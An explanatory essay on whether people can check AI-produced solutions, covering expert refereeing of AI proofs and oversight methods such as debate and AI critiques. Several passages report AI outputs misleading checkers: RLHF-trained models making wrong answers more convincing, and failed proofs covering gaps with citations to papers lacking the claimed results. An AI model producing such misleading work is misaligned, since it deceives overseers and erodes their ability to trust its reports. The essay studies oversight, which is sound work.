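Checking a solution counts as easier here if it is both faster and more often successful than producing one. Most of the evidence so far comes from people judging the work of students or colleagues, or solutions in which researchers had planted flaws. An AI system may be more capable than its checker, and it can write many solutions in the time the checker needs to read one. Its developers may also have trained it to win people's approval.

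### What a checker's approval is worth

Suppose an AI system writes 100 solutions to hard problems and 20 of them are right. A checker who accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones will accept 18 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, so only 43% of the accepted solutions are right. If the wrong solutions become persuasive enough to pass 60% of the time, the checker accepts 48 of them, and the share falls to 27%. If instead 95 of the 100 solutions are right and the original acceptance rates hold, 98% of the accepted solutions are right.

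All three results follow from one rule. The odds that an accepted solution is right equal the odds before checking, multiplied by the acceptance rate for right solutions and divided by the rate for wrong ones. In the first case, the odds start at 1 to 4 and checking triples them (90/30), giving 3 to 4. More persuasive mistakes reduce the multiplier to 1.5. To bring the odds back to 3 to 4, the producer would have to be right 33% of the time instead of 20%.

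Progress in AI could make a checker's approval either stronger or weaker evidence that a solution is right. On a fixed set of problems, a better system gets more answers right. But people tend to give better systems harder problems, so the share of right answers may not rise. Bowkis and colleagues also fear that the remaining mistakes may be the ones people are worst at catching.

When nearly all the solutions are right, checking also adds little to average accuracy. Someone who accepted all 100 solutions in the third case would be right 95% of the time, three percentage points less than the careful checker. The careful checker is still worth having if a single wrong solution could do great harm, but would accept an average of 1.5 of the five wrong ones.

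### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on human feedback by rewarding answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way to answer questions and write programs, then asked people with limited time to judge the results. This training made wrong answers more convincing to these evaluators. It corresponds to the rise from 30% towards 60% in the example above.

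A further experiment suggests that the reward was responsible. The researchers trained models on true correctness instead, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. The models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models were not rewarded for explaining their answers well, and their unconvincing explanations led many evaluators to answer "unsure".

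The way developers train a system can affect both of a checker's error rates. Rewarding the system for winning approval makes people accept more wrong answers, and rewarding it only for correctness can leave them unable to recognise right ones. This is an early result, from models that are now old and evaluators who had little time. Specialists with several days to check an answer might be fooled by persuasive mistakes much less often.

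### Choosing among many attempts

An AI system that writes many solutions can get a wrong one accepted without being persuasive. Suppose the system cannot solve a problem, and the checker accepts each wrong solution 30% of the time, independently. The chance that the checker has accepted a wrong solution is 30% after one attempt and 97% after ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) studied a similar effect with automatic judges. The task was to find a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as doubling or squaring a number. One judge ran each candidate program on eight inputs and counted how many outputs were right. The other looked only at which operations the program contained and which were next to each other. The study generated up to 2,048 candidates and kept each judge's highest-scoring one.

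When the judge ran the programs, the true score of the chosen program rose steadily with the number of candidates, from 0.08 to 0.83. With the shallow judge, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, although the judge's scores kept rising. A larger pool contains more programs that look right to the shallow judge but are wrong. In a second experiment with a much richer set of programs, the true score levelled off instead of collapsing, so the effect varies with the task.

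Reddy M and Karmakar also used language models to judge computer code. A weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, but this affected a stronger judge significantly less. An AI adversary tried to persuade the judge to give higher scores and failed. But picking the highest-scoring programs from a batch of honest attempts produced large overestimates. An AI system can therefore mislead a checker without being deceptive if someone generates many solutions and keeps the most convincing.

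These judges were all automatic, and people may behave differently. A person who reads ten attempts at the same problem may learn where they tend to go wrong, or may get tired and stop reading closely. People already commonly choose among several AI attempts. OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, for some research problems, it used human judgment to select the best of a few attempts to present.

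### Experts grade AI proofs

Those problems came from *First Proof* (February 2026), in which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted for a week. They set no formal grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, so a human expert would have to judge each attempt.

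OpenAI shared attempts at all ten problems on February 14. Although it had every reason to check carefully, it at first believed its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. On February 20, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it said the proof was wrong. It still thought at least five of the others had a high chance of being correct.

The second round, in June, was formally graded. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each problem. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone having to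 check the correction.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because of a technical fault, and timeouts damaged some of Momus's runs. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed (44%), and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. If the checker from the first example had judged the same 39 solutions, about 70% of the ones it accepted would have been right.

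The referees had an advantage that checkers of new results lack, because a correct human proof of each result already existed. In their reports, they compared several of the AI solutions with the human proofs. They could also quickly reject two attempted proofs of the opposite of the true answer. But they also had to judge reasoning that was not in the human proofs. For a problem about random processes, ProofCouncil produced a new argument that established a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof did, and all three referees judged it essentially flawless.

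### Checking takes less time than one producer and more than another

The referees did most of their grading at a two-day meeting. If all 30 worked both days, grading each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 40 minutes per solution on average, at a cost of about $12.

Checking usually took much less time than the people who first proved these results had needed, but it took longer than the AI needed to produce its solutions. The group that proved the result about random processes spent four to five weeks on it. The two people who wrote a problem about lattices described a serious effort of four to five months on it, and the referees judged two AI solutions to that problem essentially flawless.

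The argument that checking saves time usually compares two people. Leike compares 12 hours of reviewing with 1,000 hours of research, but that saving depends on how slowly people do research. If an AI system can write a proof in less than an hour, checking it takes most of the total time, even when checking is no harder than before.

One of the problems, a question in topology, also took its human authors little time to solve. They spent an hour proving a related fact and two or three hours trying to extend it, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Referees who had to read four AI solutions to that problem, some of them long and badly written, may not have saved any time over solving it themselves.

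### Where the gaps were

Abouzaid and colleagues noticed in the referees' reports that the AI solutions tended to handle routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the results they were cited for.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did this in all five of its solutions that failed:

- For a problem about maps between rectangles, it quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's own author. The theorem was nearly the same as the statement to be proved, and the paper does not contain it.
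- For a problem about weighted sums of random variables, it relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. A slightly weaker form of one of them would settle a conjecture that is still open.
- For the problem about random processes, it cited a real result incorrectly. It claimed that a property holds everywhere, when the result says only that it holds almost everywhere, which allows exceptions of probability zero.
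- For a problem about tropical geometry, it supported the crucial step with a vague paragraph and several citations to important works that were not relevant.
- For a problem about operator algebras, it cited a paper instead of proving the main technical result, and gave no hint of how to apply it.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It asked for either a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Some of the other systems' failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, which saves the checker most of the work. For example, ProofCouncil's solution to the problem about rectangles made real progress and stated clearly that the main result was not proved.

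Solutions with this pattern are hard for a less expert checker to assess because most of the steps the checker can follow are correct, and lines sampled at random would mostly be careful, valid algebra. Looking up a citation takes less competence than proving a theorem, and anyone who can read the paper about rectangles could see that the quoted theorem is not in it. But a reader would have to know the field to notice that "everywhere" should be "almost everywhere", an error the editors considered subtle for a non-expert to isolate.

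Even specialists found some gaps hard to judge. ProofCouncil's solution to the tropical geometry problem cited two sources for a crucial claim, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for ways to prove it. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it. The referees had to try to fill the gap to decide how serious it was, as Selden and Selden's account of checking would predict.

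Correct solutions could also be hard to check. One referee called a solution to the lattice problem essentially flawless, but found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that the solution was hard to check line by line. None of the solutions to two geometric problems included a figure, although mathematicians in those areas would expect one.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 mathematicians checked a more famous AI result, for which no human proof existed. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found arrangements with slightly more, and conjectured that for any exponent above 1, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by proving that for some fixed ε above zero,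 there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n¹⁺ᵋ pairs. In a simplified version of the proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value disproves the conjecture.

Nine mathematicians published that simplified version, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had asked one of them, Daniel Litt, to check the proof because it used a construction from algebraic number theory that he knew. Litt reports that it did not take him long to become convinced. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample, but he did not hesitate to call the finished proof publishable in any journal.

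These experts could therefore confirm a result they had not found and that many others had looked for without success. To do this, they needed competence in the field of the solution, which was not the field of the problem. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem before seeing the solution. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

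Wood believes the experts who checked the AI's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they spent on the proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble that group or look for a counterexample, because most experts believed the conjecture. On this account, the AI mainly showed that a counterexample existed and roughly where to look.

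Gowers describes a way to measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, or about a million for 20 bits. The hint "look for a counterexample" might be a single bit, but it is very valuable when everyone expects a proof. Someone who receives the finished proof doesn't have to search through the 2ᵏ possibilities but still needs the expertise that reconstruction in time t requires.

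This is the search argument again, but it now takes the checker's competence into account. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof would be fairly short, and shorter than those for a celebrated human proof of a related conjecture. If so, the experts who checked the proof were closer to being able to find it themselves than the problem's long history suggests.

The checkers also found that the AI's argument was more complicated than necessary. It used many prime numbers, and Will Sawin saw that one was enough. The resulting proof takes only a few pages for readers who know graduate-level number theory, which Victor Wang says made the checking relatively smooth. Wang adds that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a somewhat longer argument.

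Software later checked most of the argument too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a proof-checking system, that assumes only two earlier results. Its developers compared the statements of those two results with the original sources by hand.

The case was also selected, so, as Wood points out, it does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. Wood expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct argument, and believes mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

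### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

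Three withdrawals out of 722 suggest an error rate of at least 0.4%. Nobody could have checked hundreds of research papers closely in a day, so the early withdrawals mostly show that at least one error was quick to find. They also show how errors can spread when AI-written papers build on each other. If each paper in a chain of ten has a 98% chance of being sound on its own, independently of the others, the whole chain has only an 82% chance of being sound.

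According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that were withdrawn did not. This is weak evidence that the code prevented errors, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a randomly chosen manuscript had about a 55% chance of having no code.

Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. Someone still has to compare each formal statement with the paper, and by mid-November nobody had done this systematically. Xena's author saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

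Before the release, OpenAI took advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine unpaid advisers including Gowers, Wood and Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers. These mathematicians were asked to advise on how to release the results, not to referee them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes them as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes procedures for revising the papers and promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

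First Proof gives a rough idea of how long full refereeing would take. At a day and a half of expert time per solution, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days. This estimate is probably too low, since First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages and its referees had human proofs for comparison. The formal proofs would save some of this time, but mainly for readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true.

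### Expert time as the limit

Some evidence from 2026 supports optimism about human checking. Experts repeatedly confirmed results they had not found themselves, including a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture. They also caught serious errors in AI proofs and reached a verdict on all 39 solutions in the second round of First Proof. Mathematics had not yet fully reached what Marro and colleagues call the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer judge whole solutions or verify a reference answer.

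A pessimist can reply that all these checkers were specialists, often among the few people with the right background, and that there are not enough of them. One referee thought that only a limited number of experts could understand a flawed solution about operator algebras, and that such an expert would need two days to a week to repair it. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 referees for ten problems.

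Both are right, because they use "easier" in different senses. A specialist can sometimes check a proof in far less time than it takes to find one, and can succeed where years of searching have failed. But this does not help someone without the training, and more proofs to check do not bring more specialists to check them. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) cites the high cost of human grading and tests a system in which AI assists with the evaluation. The paper found that attempts using both Lean and computer algebra software came with correct written proofs more often than attempts using only one.

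## Whether help can replace a checker's missing competence

Where specialists are scarce, less expert checkers will have to rely on help. Researchers have tested such help by giving people questions they could not reliably answer and measuring whether an assistant improved their verdicts. Checking counts as easier here if someone with help can judge an answer they could not have found.

### The first debate experiments

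In the early experiments, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it. In some rounds the workers also saw short extracts supporting each answer, and in others they saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Workers typically took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with extracts, and 57 with both extracts and arguments.

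The arguments did not respond to each other, so the same team added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The team kept the better half of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with the arguments than without them.

Two later experiments found that debate helped judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all. Two people who had read it argued for opposite answers and could reveal short, verified quotations. The experiment compared this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters.

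| Experiment | Judges | Time or length | Correct in the comparison | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 selected freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (story and extracts) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | From a pool of 19, mostly student debaters | 2.7 rounds (consultancy: 4.0) | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Same pool | 3.8 rounds (consultancy: 4.2) | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
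| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 21 trained judges | About 9 minutes | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

The nine minutes is an estimate from the project's totals of over 1,000 hours and 6,476 judgments.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. The judges in the two-turn experiment already had extracts and some access to the story, so the experiment tested only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate raised this to 88%, but that gain includes the benefit of seeing parts of the story, which the extracts alone might have provided.

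Consultancy is a fairer comparison with debate, since the adviser also quotes the story. But it is harsh as a test of ordinary advice, because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Dishonest human advisers deceived Michael and colleagues' judges in 40% of cases. GPT-4 was much less convincing, and judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. That helps explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy with AI debaters in 2023.

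Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, with another AI model as the judge. The judge's accuracy fell as single advisers became more persuasive and rose as debaters did. If this also holds for people, debate should become more useful relative to a single adviser as AI improves.

### Missing information and missing skill

Hiding the story deprives the judges of information. They could read and reason as well as anyone, and people with unlimited access to the story answer about nine in ten of these questions correctly. One question is whether an alien ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. A debater can say that the story never mentions bounty hunters. If it did, the opponent could quote the line, and any judge would understand it.

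Seeing every part of an argument does not give a checker the skill to judge it. The students who accepted the Seldens' argument (d) had every line in front of them. Quoting the second line again would not have helped them unless they could see that it assumed the conclusion. Similarly, a debater can show a novice the exact sentence in a proof that the two sides dispute, and the novice may still not know who is right.

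Judges could also trust the quotations without checking them, because software confirmed that each one matched the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A verified quotation works like a certificate for what a text contains, but no comparable tool can confirm that an informal argument is sound.

Both teams acknowledge that their experiments cover only cases where the checker lacks access to information. The results are encouraging for work such as searching company records, where the decisive evidence is often easy to understand but hard to find. They give much less support to the idea that debate would let an untrained person judge a research proof.

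### Advice that is usually right

An AI system in practical use is normally right more than half the time, so someone who simply trusts it may do quite well. Checking is worthwhile only if it does better than simple trust. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, spending about seven minutes on each. They were right 55% of the time before consulting an AI model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

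Each person in the study received three questions that the model had answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly, for a total of 576 right answers and 192 wrong ones. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. But they scored 71% overall, so they must have rejected about 100 of the model's right answers, losing more by overruling it than they gained.

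Even the 72 successes did not all come from good checking. In 20 of them, the model changed its mind and supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people found contradictions in what the model told them or pieced the answer together from its replies. The rest included accidents and lucky guesses. Finding contradictions is a checking skill, but it would not work on a system that was wrong without contradicting itself.

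Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, so seeing the other side may have made them less inclined to defer to it. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

Seven minutes is short for a legal question, so participants in the second study had more time and better sources. They were 106 freelancers, paid to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. All of them saw an AI answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. For one Lojban translation, the AI suggested looking up the words for "cry" and "scream".

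The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Experts had confirmed that, whenever the AI was wrong, at least one suggestion on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The freelancers with the list therefore had a useful suggestion and time to follow it, but they also had several less useful ones and an AI answer that looked plausible. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

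An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed more promising, because people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people did well partly by relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model does not.

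### Debate about unfamiliar science

The newest human experiment on debate hid no text from the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people without expertise in the topics, which were scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

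In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate of at most 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The paper's main results do not include reading times.

More than half of the gain from 41% to 57.6% could come from people losing confidence in false beliefs, because a group that starts at 41% would rise to 50% if everyone switched to guessing. The percentages also imply about 90 judges in this condition, which gives a standard error of about five points, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

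Still, the difference between debate and a single adviser is in the same direction as in the earlier experiments. After a debate, people gave only 28% of their verdicts with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a specialist.

Combining several judges' answers helped more than letting the judges talk. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, small groups who discussed the debate for three to ten minutes stayed at about 62%. In the puzzle about Linda, one correct member often persuaded a group, but there anyone could follow the proof, and a person who happens to be right about the history of aviation has no such proof to offer.

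These judges mostly lacked knowledge rather than reasoning skill, so this was again partly a test of missing information. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, they had no verified quotations and had to decide which debater's facts to believe. That may be why they did so much worse, though the two groups also differed in training and judged different questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held beliefs about the subject. People were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time. Replacing the human judge with an AI might raise accuracy, but someone would have to decide whether to trust the AI judge. Debate also does not reliably help AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while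 Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

### Critiques that point to flaws

An assistant can also list possible flaws for the person to confirm. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this with summaries of stories and articles. Paid reviewers looked for flaws in each summary, either alone or with eight AI-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot.

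Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. They took about as long either way, or slightly longer with help because they wrote more. The summary's writer considered about the same share of their criticisms valid (71% with help, 73% without). But reviewers made more criticisms with help, so false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The reviewers had the original text and could understand it, so they mainly lacked attention. For example, one summary of a story about a king left out that the story took place in a video game. An AI critique flagged the omission, which anyone could confirm by looking back at the text. The critiques helped by showing reviewers where to look, but the reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

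Code requires more specialised knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors, typically with five years' Python experience, review programs into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers could run the code, yet they caught substantially fewer bugs than AI critics did. The researchers mainly blame short reviews, which took about 50 minutes each, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, for instance of a particular software library.

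One critique concerned a program that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". A programmer who had missed this flaw could confirm it in seconds. Someone who had never programmed might understand it too, because the critique included an example of how the check fails.

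AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from an AI critique caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They also wrote more thorough reviews than people without help. The reviewers mainly contributed by rejecting false alarms, which requires knowing enough to tell a real bug from an invented one. Someone without that knowledge could only accept or reject the whole list.

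Studies like these test whether people find more flaws, not whether they can tell when a solution is sound. In the tests with inserted bugs, every program was faulty, so no reviewer could wrongly reject a good one. If a supervisor received mostly sound work, false alarms would make up a larger share of the reported flaws.

### Whether the helper can check

How much an assistant can help a human checker depends on how well the assistant itself checks solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, the collection of 200 AI solutions to olympiad-level problems, Pandit and colleagues asked three AI models to judge each step of their own solutions. With exceptions on only a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers conclude that a model may not need to be as powerful as the best solution-writing models to check their work.

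However, this comparison favours checking. Suppose a model writes 100 steps and gets 60 right. If it then approves every step without reading it, 60 of its verdicts are right, the same as its score for writing. If it instead approves 57 of the 60 right steps and rejects eight of the 40 wrong ones, 65 verdicts are right. The model now appears better at checking than at producing, although it has missed 80% of the errors.

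A model's checking score is higher than its writing score whenever it correctly rejects more steps than it wrongly rejects. That shows some ability to check, but not enough to make the model a safe assistant. On problems where a model gets most steps wrong, it can even beat its writing score by rejecting every step.

Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their models solved nearly all the problems but often accepted flawed reasoning that led to a right answer. The results differ partly because Sun and colleagues counted only how often models rejected these flawed solutions, so a model that approved everything would have scored zero. Pandit and colleagues counted every verdict, including the approval of sound steps. The problems also differed. Most of the olympiad problems were open-ended, so models usually had no final answer to compare, and they wrote many wrong steps, which left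 plenty of room for a higher checking score.

In *Hard2Verify*, even a fairly strong model accepted a proof that two expressions were always equal, although the argument showed only that they were equal at a single point. Human annotators caught the error. An assistant that approves such steps would falsely reassure novices about the kind of gap they tend to miss.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models as both producers and checkers of solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, though how strongly the two were linked depended on the problems' difficulty. Checkers caught fewer of the mistakes made by stronger producers. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a checker that rejected a right answer because the reasoning behind it was bad would have been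 marked wrong. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well models check reasoning.

A similar problem arises when AI systems oversee stronger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 that compared four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for hidden weaknesses in code. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four methods worked less well as the overseen system became stronger.

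An assistant may also detect that an answer is poor without being able to explain why, as Saunders and colleagues sometimes found with their models. A warning without an explanation might persuade a person to reject an answer, but it gives them nothing to check.

### What the person still has to judge

A judge can have good help and still reach the wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between humans that judges had decided wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. Better training for judges could reduce the first problem, and better debaters could reduce the second.

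Help works best when it turns the question into one the checker can already answer. A quotation can supply a missing fact, and an input that makes a program fail can show that a bug is real. In both cases the checker can judge the disputed point without the skill needed to write the solution or find the flaw.

Some disputes can't be reduced in this way. In the First Proof solution that had "everywhere" in place of "almost everywhere", an assistant could point to the missing word, and anyone could confirm it by reading the cited theorem. But if a second assistant replied that the exceptions made no difference to the proof, the person checking would have to understand how the proof used the property, or else choose which assistant to trust.
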